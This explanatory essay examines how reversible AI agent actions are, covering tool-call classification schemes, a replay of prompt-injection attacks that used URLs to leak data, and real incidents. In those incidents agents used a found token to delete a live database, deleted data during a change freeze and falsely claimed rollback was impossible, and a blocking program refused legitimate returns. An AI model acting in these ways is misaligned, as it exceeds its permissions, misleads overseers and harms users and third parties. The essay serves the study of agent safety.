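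Removing the item from the cart has no strong budget, because each time the agent tries to put it back, the item may become unavailable and the agent then has to search again. Under the fairness assumption, the agent will eventually succeed if it keeps trying, but nobody can say in advance how many attempts it will need. By contrast, adding the item to the cart has a strong budget of 1, because one more action always undoes it.

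The unlimited cost comes from requiring a return to the exact earlier state. Most shoppers who regret an order want their money back and don't care whether the item is in their cart. In this model, cancelling or returning the order gets the money back at a cost of 1 or 10 units, with no loop. Accepting an equivalent state can therefore put a modest limit on a cost that would otherwise have none.

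Canonaco and colleagues then applied their method to 1,871 actions from the 20 planning problems that Med and colleagues had used. They found a possible way back for 900 actions. For 383 of these they could put a limit on the worst-case cost, while for 506 they found a guaranteed way back with no such limit. Almost all of the 506 came from a single problem, so the proportions could easily differ in other problems. The search considered only some of the possible routes, and a wider search might find limits for some of the 506.

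The researchers recommend that an agent ask for human approval before any action whose worst-case cost of reversal has no acceptable limit. The rule is cautious because it ignores how likely the worst case is. Their planning models contain no probabilities, so the researchers can't calculate an average cost, which a shop that knows 2 per cent of its customers return their orders would probably want. The cost units are also artificial. When the researchers raised the cost of each action according to how many variables it involves, the average weak budget rose from about 4.5 to 17.2, although the same actions remained reversible. Anyone using the method on a real shop would have to supply the prices.

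### Acting now or waiting to learn

Even when an agent can undo a mistake at acceptable cost, acting may have been a poor choice if waiting would have prevented the mistake. Economists studied this trade-off in decisions about land and investment. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that when people expect to learn more later, an irreversible choice takes away a valuable chance to use what they learn. The value of keeping that chance is called option value, and it exists even for someone who cares only about average results, not risk.

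Suppose the coffee shop's agent is considering ordering a batch of novelty mugs. With probability 0.6 they will sell and the shop will gain £100. Otherwise it will lose £120. The agent could order now with no right of return, or order now from a supplier that takes back unsold mugs, at a total cost to the shop of £30. It could also wait a week until it knows whether the mugs will sell, which would cost £5 whatever it then decides.

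| Choice | Mugs sell (0.6) | Mugs don't sell (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order now, no return | +£100 | −£120 | £12 |
| Wait, then decide | +£95 | −£5 | £55 |
| Order now, return if unsold | +£100 | −£30 | £48 |

Ordering the mugs irreversibly gains £12 on average, but waiting is worth £43 more because the agent can then avoid the bad order. The right to return the mugs adds £36 to the value of ordering, so waiting is still the better choice.

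The cost of waiting arises every time, whereas the cost of undoing arises only after a mistake. If waiting costs $w$, undoing costs $c$ and the action is right with probability $p$, undoing is better when

$$(1-p)\,c < w.$$

Here that means $0.4c < 5$, so ordering first is better than waiting only if a return costs less than £12.50. If the agent is reliable enough that the mugs have a 95 per cent chance of selling, the limit rises to £100, and ordering with a £30 return becomes better than waiting. So a shop might sensibly let an accurate agent act first and correct its rare mistakes, while making a less accurate one wait for approval.

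The example assumes that the shop loses nothing except the £30 between placing the order and returning the mugs. Any interim harm would also have to fit within the £12.50. The example also assumes that the undo always works. If returning the mugs cost only £5 but the supplier sometimes kept that money and refused the return, ordering now would beat waiting only if the supplier accepted more than about 94 per cent of returns.

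The agent may learn nothing by waiting. If the shop can only find out whether the mugs will sell by putting them on sale, a week's delay costs £5 and leaves the shop with the same risk. Ordering with a right of return is then clearly the best choice. For many small decisions, such as trying a new product description, the shop learns by acting and watching what happens.

### Who pays and who decides

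All these calculations treat the cost of undoing an action as a single number, as if it all fell on one person. In practice, the agent's principal usually decides whether to undo the action, but other people bear part of the cost. Zhai and colleagues call a compensated state acceptable if it fits the user's revised instructions. A hotel that loses a booking because the user changed their mind has no say in whether the result is acceptable, and its loss doesn't lower the agent's score on StreamBench.

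The mugs show how this can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the return still costs £30 in total, but the shop pays only £5 of it. The supplier pays the other £25, because it has to inspect and repack the mugs. Ordering now is then worth £58 on average to the shop, compared with £55 for waiting. Once the supplier's costs are included, ordering now is worth only £48. An agent that looks after the shop's money will order now, although waiting would be better for the shop and the supplier together.

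Small burdens spread over many people are especially easy to overlook. If the coffee shop emails a correction to all 6,000 customers on its mailing list and each spends a minute on it, they spend 100 hours in total. The shop spends perhaps ten minutes writing the email, and it may never notice how much time its customers lost, because hardly anyone will complain about losing a minute.

The opposite problem occurs when the people harmed would accept a remedy but the principal doesn't think it is worth providing. An agent might overcharge a customer by £2 when issuing a refund costs the shop £6 in staff time. The shop could decide that the mistake isn't worth correcting, which would leave the customer £2 short through no fault of their own. An automated rule that compares only the shop's costs would produce the same result every time.

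Agreeing on terms beforehand can settle many of these disputes. A hotel that allows free cancellation until Friday has already accepted the cost of a Thursday cancellation and can include it in its prices. A supplier can charge a £25 restocking fee, which makes the shop consider the cost of returns when it orders. An agent can look up such terms before it acts, as SagaLLM's agents do when they record cancellation policies along with their bookings.

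People affected by an unexpected mistake have usually not agreed in advance what compensation they would accept. When MediaWorld asked customers to return their underpriced iPads, it was guessing. The coffee shop's manager faces the same problem with the 85 buyers. She can work out what refunds and vouchers would cost the shop, but she has to ask the woman who sold her old machine whether £43.20 and an apology are acceptable.

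## Can an agent's actions be sorted by reversibility before they are taken?

Few software tools come with information on whether their effects can be undone. An agent may have hundreds of tools, and its principal has to decide in advance which calls it can make without approval. Some researchers give each tool a fixed reversibility label, while others have a program search for a way to undo each call when the agent proposes it.

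### Five classes of tool call

Waghmare and Sufi sort an agent's actions into five classes, each with a default rule for how much the agent may do without asking. The examples here come from the coffee shop.

| Class | Recovery | Default rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Look up a price |
| R1, restorable | The principal can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Edit a private draft that has a saved history |
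| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Place an order that the supplier will cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Remove an employee's access to the order system |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone | Email a customer |

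An action belongs in R1 only if it meets all three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, a principal who can write it back without help, and no outside observers. R2 is close to "reversible at acceptable cost", but only the principal has to accept the result. No class corresponds to "reversed before harm", because the classes describe what people could do after a call, not how soon they will do it.

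An ordinary program assigns the class, without using a language model. It looks up the tool in a registry, which normally lists the class of the tool's broadest effect. It then checks the call's arguments, which are the details the agent filled in. For example, a call that only previews a change to a file can get a lower class than one that makes the change. An unknown tool counts as R4. The company running the agent can lower a class by saving a copy of the affected data first, but it can't lower the class of a disclosure.

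The classifier gave the expected class in all 738 checks. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the classifier's own rules, so the checks show only that it follows those rules. They acknowledge that they haven't shown it can handle hidden automation, such as the mailing program that picks up the coffee shop's prices.

### Testing the registry's labels

The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Waghmare and Sufi, who drafted its labels with AI assistance, put 62.1 per cent of the tools in R0 and 21.5 per cent in R4. Of the 203 tools outside R0, 115 are in R4, so by these labels more than half of the tools that change anything can do something irreversible.

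Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and assigned a class to 148 of them. The new class matched the registry for 75 tools.

| Registry class | Tools in registry | Reviewed | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 18 | 18 (2 left unrated) | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 39 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 115 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

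The 51 per cent match rate probably understates the rate for the whole registry, because the review included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise the rate to about 74 per cent. Most of that comes from read-only tools, which are easy to classify.

The disagreement over R1 matters more in practice because the default rules let an agent use R1 tools without asking, and the review moved 30 of the 31 into classes where the agent has to ask or draw on a budget. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it, so two people who know exactly what a tool does could still disagree about its class.

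The review can't establish which labels are right, because Sufi is a co-author of the study and approved an AI system's proposals in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. At least one proposal, to put a browser search tool in R0, was wrong because the tool has an option that makes it write to a file.

Many MCP tools also carry hints from their developers about whether they only read data, might destroy it or interact with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi used these hints to sort the tools into classes. Tools that only read became R0, and any others that interact with outside systems became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if they might destroy data and R1 if not.

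The classes derived from the hints could be compared with the registry's for 481 tools, and they differed for 118. The hints gave a higher class for 85 of these and a lower one for 33. No combination of hints can produce R2, because the hints don't cover refunds or cancellation fees. For 61 tools, the choice of labels determined whether the agent had to ask before acting. Under the hints, it could act alone with 20 tools that required asking under the registry, and had to ask about 41 that did not. Because the registry is itself a draft, these differences don't measure how often the hints are wrong.

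### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi tested the classes on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, from two public test suites. They counted the calls at which their program would have paused to ask a human. Of the runs, 949 included a prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

For this test, the program also classified every call that could send data out as R4 once the agent had read any data, unless the call's destination was on an approved list. The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action.

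| When the program pauses | Attack actions caught (of 29) | Pauses in 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before anything except reading | 18 | 1,895 |
| By class, with the rule about leaks | 29 | 1,904 |
| By class, with web reading treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

All 11 extra catches depend on treating web reading as a possible leak. Whoever runs a site sees the addresses requested from it, so an attacker can trick an agent into revealing private details by putting them in an address. This precaution is sensible, but a company could add it to a much simpler system. Without it, the five classes caught the same number of attack actions as pausing before every change, with almost the same number of pauses.

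The classes made so little difference because the program pauses for R2, R3 and R4 alike, and few changes qualify for R1. The classes might help more if a company set a budget for R2 actions, which the replay did not include.

The replay also suggests the pauses would be a burden. In the runs without an attack, the program would have stopped more than a fifth of calls. Of the 770 such runs that originally succeeded, 651 would have paused at least once. People may not put up with this for long. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions.

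Saving copies of files beforehand would have removed 15 of the pauses, 14 of them in runs with planted instructions, without letting any of the 29 attack actions through. But an agent could still follow an attacker's instructions by making a change that is easy to undo, so a company can't rely on reversibility alone to decide what to allow. The replay used old recordings, so nobody approved or refused anything, and the results don't measure how much harm the pauses would have prevented.

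### Scoring a plan by its weakest step

A fixed label can't account for the current state when the agent calls a tool. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that searches, before each change a customer-service agent makes, for a sequence of tools that would undo it. The program uses a hand-written catalogue of which tools undo which and a snapshot of the current records.

Each undo step gets a score from 0 to 1. The person who writes the catalogue gives each entry a weight $w$ for their confidence in it, and each kind of compensation a loss $\ell$, such as a cancellation fee as a fraction of the price.

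| How the action can be undone | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | $w$ |
| The tool can reverse its own effect while some condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at a loss | $w(1-\ell)$ |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It has an effect on people or systems outside | 0 |

The score of the whole sequence $\pi$ is the score of its weakest step $u$:

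$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

The program blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the best score is below 0.80. Suppose a catalogue entry has a weight of 0.95 and compensation loses 10 per cent. The score is $0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$, so the call goes ahead. If the loss is 20 per cent, the score is $0.95 \times 0.80 = 0.76$, and the program blocks the call. A plan whose steps score 1, 0.99 and 0.855 gets 0.855 overall. Adding an email to a customer reduces the plan's score to 0.

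Taking the minimum prevents several easily reversed steps from hiding an irreversible one, but it ignores losses that add up. Ten bookings that would each lose 10 per cent if cancelled get the same score as one such booking. The program calculates a total loss, but uses it only to choose among sequences that have already passed. If the loss is a fraction of the price, the score is also the same for a £5 fee on a £50 ticket and a £500 fee on a £5,000 one.

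The multiplication combines two different problems. An author who is 95 per cent confident of a 10 per cent loss gets 0.855, and so does one who is 90 per cent confident of a 5 per cent loss. The second author expects a smaller fee but thinks the catalogue is more likely to be wrong, in which case the action may be impossible to reverse. A company might care much more about that possibility than about the fee.

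Kang and colleagues tested the program on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with up to 150 runs for each combination of model and company. The benchmark gave each run a reward for completing the task. The table shows how the average reward changed when they added the program.

| Model | Airline reward without the program | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecoms |
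|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

The reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. For the two models that did best on the airline tasks without the program, it fell in five of their six combinations. All of these models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so the program might well lower a current agent's reward overall.

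The airline improvements may come from stopping a weak agent from changing records, rather than from searching for ways to undo its changes. In a separate test with Qwen3 8B, Kang and colleagues accepted only exact reversals. The airline catalogue contains none, because rebooking a cancelled trip creates a new reservation number, so the program refused nearly every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests.

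In the retail tasks, the program most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which customers may have been entitled to request. It also blocked cancellations. People use these actions to undo a purchase, but a return is itself often hard to undo, so a rule that allows only reversible actions can prevent an agent from correcting its own mistakes.

Reward is also a poor measure of safety, because a refusal could lower it by stopping a legitimate request or raise it by stopping a mistake that would have been easy to correct. Kang and colleagues had no independent labels showing which of the 1,745 blocked calls would have caused harm, so they can't say how much harm the program prevented.

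### Counting tools and counting calls

In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of tool calls appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 calls in its sample. It drew the sample at random from calls made through its public API, which lets customers connect their own software to Claude. Claude classified each call using the call's context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far.

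There are several reasons not to treat 0.8 per cent as a general rate:

- The calls came from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half were for software engineering.
- Tasks that require many calls, such as repeatedly editing files, count for more in the sample than tasks that require only a few.
- Claude could not tell real use from safety tests, so some apparently irreversible actions may have been simulated.
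- Anthropic checked the method against internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons its staff could not inspect the customers' data.

The registry's 21.5 per cent doesn't contradict this estimate. The two figures use different definitions and cover different software, and the registry counts each tool once, whereas Anthropic counts each use. If the coffee shop's agent has eight tools that read or make reversible changes and two that send emails and issue refunds, 20 per cent of its tools are costly or impossible to undo. If it makes 99 price lookups and sends one email, 1 per cent of its calls are costly or impossible to undo. If it spends the afternoon answering customers, that share could be 60 per cent.

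Zhai and colleagues overlook this difference. They claim that if an agent takes $n$ actions in a task with reversibility ratio $\rho$ (the share of tools that are idempotent or reversible), the expected number of actions with an unavoidable cost is at least $(1-\rho)n$. For the coffee shop's agent, $\rho$ is 0.8, so at least 20 of 100 calls should have such a cost, but the agent that looked up 99 prices made only one call that did.

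The expected number of costly calls depends on how often the agent uses each tool. If tool $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of its calls, the number is

$$n \sum_{i \in \text{costly}} p_i.$$

This is at least $(1-\rho)n$ only if the agent uses the costly tools at least as often, on average, as the others. Zhai and colleagues neither state that condition nor prove the claim. Many agents will not meet the condition, because they read and draft much more often than they send or pay.

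Their own benchmark doesn't meet it either. One StreamBench task, planning an event, has 15 steps. The first eight only read or make reversible changes, so at most seven can be costly. For the claim to hold at a ratio of 0.25, the lowest they tested, at least 11 would have to be costly.

The ratio also did not predict how hard it was to adapt to a change of instructions. With a ratio of 1, the Revision Absorber scored 0.19 points lower than an agent that knew about the change from the start. The gap was 0.77 at a ratio of 0.75, 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25. Having no costly tools clearly helped, but among tasks that had some, the gap shrank as the ratio fell.

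A small share of calls can still account for a large share of failures. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) separated steps that change something from steps that don't, and compared how mistakes in each relate to failure. Each additional deviation in a step that changes something reduced the odds of success by up to 92 per cent on airline tasks and 96 per cent on retail tasks. If an agent had an 80 per cent chance of success, a 92 per cent cut in the odds would reduce that chance to about 24 per cent. Some of these mistakes may be reversible, but the result suggests that an agent can be risky even if it rarely changes anything.

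### Disagreement over a sent email

Sources can disagree about how to classify even a common action. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count it as irreversible if the agent meant it for outsiders, and Kang and colleagues give it a score of zero. Anthropic also uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action.

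Zhai and colleagues ask whether the final state is acceptable under the user's new instructions. If the user wanted guests to know about an outdoor party and the second email tells them, the agent has succeeded. This assumes that the guests read the correction and haven't acted on the first email, and that receiving two emails doesn't matter.

Waghmare and Sufi classify sending a message by whether anyone can take back what the recipient has learned, even if the sender can delete the stored message. But if an agent changes a booking and the booking system automatically emails the customer, they classify the action by how easily someone can restore the booking. The agent would therefore have to ask before emailing the customer itself but might not have to ask before changing the booking, even though the customer could receive the same words either way. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this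 boundary needs clearer guidance.

Kang and colleagues assume that once an effect leaves the system, the program should not count on undoing it. Their rule covers deliveries, outgoing messages and even transferring a customer to a human agent, regardless of what anyone says. The rule is easy to apply, but it gives an agent that asks a colleague for help the same score as one that sends a customer's address to a stranger.

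The disagreement is partly about which sense of reversibility to use. Zhai and colleagues ask whether an action can be undone at an acceptable cost, while the others mostly ask whether it can be undone at all. The content of the email matters too. If the coffee shop sends the wrong opening hours for next month, a correction the same day will probably be enough. If it sends one customer's address to another, a correction won't make the recipient forget it. Both emails use the same tool, so any scheme that sorts actions only by tool must put them in the same class.

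### What developers tell their models

If no separate program checks each call, the model has to judge which actions need care. OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec. It tells them to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It also lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the impact of mistakes. In *our approach to the model spec*, the company says it wants agents to fill in missing details on their own while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

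Anthropic's constitution for Claude, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, counts reversibility towards the severity of a harm and gives first priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. An agent following these rules could reasonably pause before sending the coffee shop's offer to 6,000 people, but only if it recognised that changing the price would send the offer.

Both companies rely on the model's judgement here, and evidence about how well this works is limited. Anthropic examined 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code and found that 11 per cent of Claude's stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35 per cent were to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. To find out, researchers would also need to know how often it carried on when it should have asked.

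## When does a reversal come too late?

A company can correctly classify an agent's action as reversible, have a working way to undo it, and still undo it too late. A reversal prevents harm only if the whole reversal is finished before somebody gets hurt.

### The timing condition

Someone has to notice the mistake, decide to undo it and carry out the recovery. The reversal is in time only if

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{recover}} < T_{\text{harm}},$$

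where $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the action to the first harm.

People rarely know $T_{\text{harm}}$ in advance, so it makes sense to treat it as random. Suppose harm arrives after one hour on average, and is equally likely to begin in any minute if it hasn't begun already. If the whole reversal takes time $R$ and the average time to harm is $\mu$, then

$$P(\text{too late}) = 1 - e^{-R/\mu}.$$

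A two-hour reversal is too late with probability $1 - e^{-2} \approx 0.86$, and a ten-minute one with probability $1 - e^{-1/6} \approx 0.15$. An average of one hour doesn't mean that the first hour is safe. To bring the probability below 5 per cent, the company would have to finish the reversal within about three minutes.

Speeding up only the recovery may help very little. Suppose the two hours consist of 100 minutes before anyone notices, 10 minutes to decide and 10 minutes to restore the data. An instant restore button would reduce the probability of being too late from 0.86 to 0.84. An alert that cut the time before anyone notices to 10 minutes would reduce it to 0.39.

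The number of people exposed also matters. If ten customers each face harm after an hour on average, independently of one another, the first harm occurs after six minutes on average, and a reversal that takes ten minutes has a 0.81 probability of coming too late to protect all ten. The reversal is still well worth doing, because on average it comes too late for only 1.5 of the customers, compared with 8.6 for a reversal that takes two hours.

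In practice, the risk of harm often rises sharply at a particular time instead of staying constant. The coffee shop's wrong price could do little damage before the mailing went out at 10.00, so a correction at 9.59 would have been nearly as good as one at 9.41.

### Errors that nobody notices

If nobody notices an error, $T_{\text{detect}}$ is infinite and no undo can help. If 30 per cent of an agent's errors went unnoticed in the one-hour example, a ten-minute reversal would be in time for only 59 per cent of errors, and even an instant one would not correct the unnoticed 30 per cent.

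A plausible wrong entry is harder to notice than a missing database. Suppose the coffee shop's agent changes the flat number in one of every 500 delivery addresses. Each affected customer sees one missing parcel and probably blames the courier, while the agent's log records a successful update. Developers can't retrain the agent on these mistakes because they don't know about them.

A long delay can also destroy the means of recovery. If the shop keeps 30 days of backups and discovers the problem after six weeks, its oldest backup dates from day 12. Every remaining backup contains the wrong addresses from the first 12 days, so the shop can no longer look up the right ones, as it could have, in principle, before the older backups were deleted.

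### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It lost its database on Friday, 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before he knew whether anyone could recover the data.

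The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. In an unrelated file it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web addresses, but that also allowed deleting data. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

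Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup. When people arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them. He expected that problem to take weeks to clean up.

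Reports differ on how much data PocketOS eventually recovered. Techzine says that the company could not fully recover the past few months of data. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete and reproduces a post by Crane, dated Monday 27 April, saying that Railway had recovered the data. Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) also reports Crane's confirmation. On Railway's side, Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer is "back up with all their data".

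Techzine's version matches the situation over the weekend, so it probably describes things before the rescue. Crane's confirmation is good evidence of a full recovery because he had been criticising Railway harshly and had contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to exaggerate its success. But "all their data" presumably means the data as of Friday, and someone would still have had to merge it with any bookings the rental companies had entered or reconstructed since.

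The deletion was reversible in principle, although Crane had no way of knowing this on Friday. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, whether or not a customer sets up backups. The agent's request had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable on Railway's website. The burden of recovery is harder to judge, because Railway has not put a figure on its own work and much of the burden fell on rental companies that had no part in the mistake. The reversal clearly came after harm had been done. The Saturday bookings were back in the database by Monday, but the customers who made them had already arrived at rental desks where staff could not find their names.

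Nearly all the delay came from recovery. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. If that interface had allowed the same 48 hours, Crane could probably have restored the database on Friday afternoon.

### Replit

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the agent, and held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

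LatestLY quotes Lemkin as saying that the agent had called a rollback "impossible in this case" because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The false claim had already spread by then, and Analytics India Magazine reported as fact that the deletion could not be reversed.

Recovery was quick once Lemkin attempted it. The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, describing a "one-click restore" for the whole project. The problem was $T_{\text{decide}}$, because someone who believes their data is gone has no reason to click the restore button and may start rebuilding everything by hand. Lemkin told Fortune that, with what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

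The deletion was reversible in principle, apparently with modest losses. Lemkin lost time, and NDTV reports that Masad promised him a refund. It is less clear whether the deletion was reversed before it caused harm. Fortune describes no harm to the executives or companies in the database, so the damage may have been limited to Lemkin's own work and his trust in the product.

Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. Its spokesperson told IT Brew that it also made the agent search Replit's documentation to give users more accurate information about recovery. This should help, but a user would still do better to ask the hosting company or try the restore function than to rely on the agent that made the mistake. In PocketOS's case, too, the agent called deleting a volume irreversible, but Railway recovered the data.

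Sometimes the loss appears to be permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

### Soft deletion

With soft deletion, a program marks data as deleted but erases it only after a set period. Railway now waits 48 hours before erasing any data deleted through its website or programming interface. This makes recovery much faster, but the deletion may still cause harm immediately.

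If a soft-deleted database goes offline immediately, the rental desks lose their bookings as they did in April, although someone can restore the database within minutes. If it stays online for the 48 hours, the desks can keep working, but the staff may not notice that a deletion is pending. A system that keeps the data online therefore needs to send a warning to someone who will read it.

The waiting period also has to last longer than it takes to detect a problem. A 48-hour period that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a company that first checks its systems on Monday would be too late.

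Soft deletion covers only the commands its designers thought of. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway customer docrocket-mad asked the company to search its disaster backups after a command had deleted tables inside a database. The storage volume was still there, so a delay on deleting volumes would not have helped.

### Delayed sending and staged release

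Some email programs wait before sending a message so that the user can cancel it. If an agent's messages wait for a time $d$, and can do no harm until they go out, the timing condition becomes

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{recover}} < d + T_{\text{harm}}.$$

In the earlier example, a one-hour hold would reduce the probability that a two-hour reversal comes too late from 0.86 to 0.63, and a two-hour hold would reduce it to zero.

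Delaying a message only helps if somebody can find the mistake while the message is waiting. The coffee shop's employee noticed the wrong price because the email led so many customers to order the machine. If the shop had held the mailing until 11.00, the orders would have come an hour later, and she would probably have noticed an hour later too. The shop needs a check that doesn't depend on customers, such as a program that stops any offer priced at less than half of last week's price.

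IT Brew describes a cleaning company's system in which one agent reads job-completion forms and updates the company's records, which affect payouts. A second agent holds new records in a temporary store, checks them for duplicates and signs of overwriting, and notifies an employee who can undo a mistake. Railway similarly lets customers collect several changes and review them before any takes effect.

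Staged release lets an action affect a few people before it affects everyone. The coffee shop could email 100 customers first and wait an hour before emailing the other 5,900. This would limit the damage but also make the mistake harder to spot. The full mailing produced 85 orders from 6,000 emails, so 100 emails would produce one or two, which would look like an ordinary morning. A small first stage works best when staff or a program examines each result instead of waiting for an unusual total.

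### Holding output until it is final

Designers of fault-tolerant computers, which have to keep working after a failure, faced a similar problem long before AI agents existed. These computers regularly save a copy of their state, called a checkpoint, and return to it after a crash. They can then repeat a calculation, but returning to a checkpoint can't recover banknotes that a customer has already taken from a cash machine.

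A 2002 survey by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, sets out the usual rule. The system holds output to the outside world until it can guarantee that no later failure will force it to roll back to a point before the output. For example, a cash machine would:

1. Work out that it should pay the customer £50.
2. Save the withdrawal, and whatever is needed to reconstruct the calculation, where a crash can't destroy them.
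3. Pay out the money.

If the machine crashes after the third step, it can recover a state that includes the withdrawal. If it paid before saving, a crash in between could leave the customer with £50 and the bank with no record of the withdrawal.

The rule protects against crashes but not against bad decisions. A system that safely records a wrong price of £43.20 will still send it to 6,000 people. The cash machine can stop waiting once its record is saved, but an agent's mistake may come to light at any time. A company that holds an agent's output therefore has to set a time limit or wait for somebody's approval, and it may still want to take the output back later.

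### Restoring an agent does not recall its messages

Many agent programs also save checkpoints so that a user can rewind the agent after an error. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, point out that rewinding restores the agent's own state but can't undo what the agent has done through outside services. They attribute this limit to the same problem of committing output.

Restoring a checkpoint can even make the agent repeat the action. Suppose the coffee shop's agent refunds a customer £432 and then crashes. Its program restores a checkpoint from just before the refund. The customer has the money, but the agent's context no longer includes the refund, so the agent issues a second one.

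Payment services often prevent duplicate payments by attaching a reference number to each request and ignoring any request whose number they have already processed. A conventional program can resend the original number after a restore. But a language model may write a slightly different request with a new number, and the service will treat it as a new payment.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the agent repeated its action in all 10 runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the 10 that didn't. The experiment used simulated outside services and a single model, and the researchers placed the checkpoint just before the action, so it shows that restoring can cause duplicate actions but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related problems, such as repeated charges and emails, in 12 agent frameworks (software for building agents).

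An agent may repeat an action because of its framework rather than its model. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five frameworks continue after an interruption, mostly without using a language model. CrewAI repeated completed actions after restoring a checkpoint, although its documentation said it would not. LangGraph avoided repeating completed work after a pause for human input but could repeat it after a crash. LlamaIndex Workflows warns developers that some earlier steps will run again and tells them to make those steps safe to repeat.

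A human approval may not prevent duplicates either. Khan paused a LangGraph task until someone approved an action, then had several processes resume the task at the same time. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the action, so one approval could release several payments. Khan also built a fix in which a shared database marks the approval as used before any process can act. In tests, it let one process act and refused the rest. Khan had not yet released the code when the study appeared, so other researchers could not readily check these results.

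Both studies suggest keeping a record of outside actions somewhere that a restore won't erase. Before issuing a refund, the coffee shop's software could check whether it had already refunded that order. Zheng and colleagues propose having a second language model compare each new request with the record, because the agent may word a repeated request differently. They have not tested this and acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes. For a simple refund, an ordinary program could create the reference number from the order number, so the reference number would stay the same whatever the agent writes.

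### What delay costs

A hold delays every action, including the correct ones. If a share $e$ of actions are mistaken, a check catches a share $q$ of those mistakes during the hold, and each catch prevents harm worth $H$, then the hold is worthwhile when

$$e\,q\,H > k,$$

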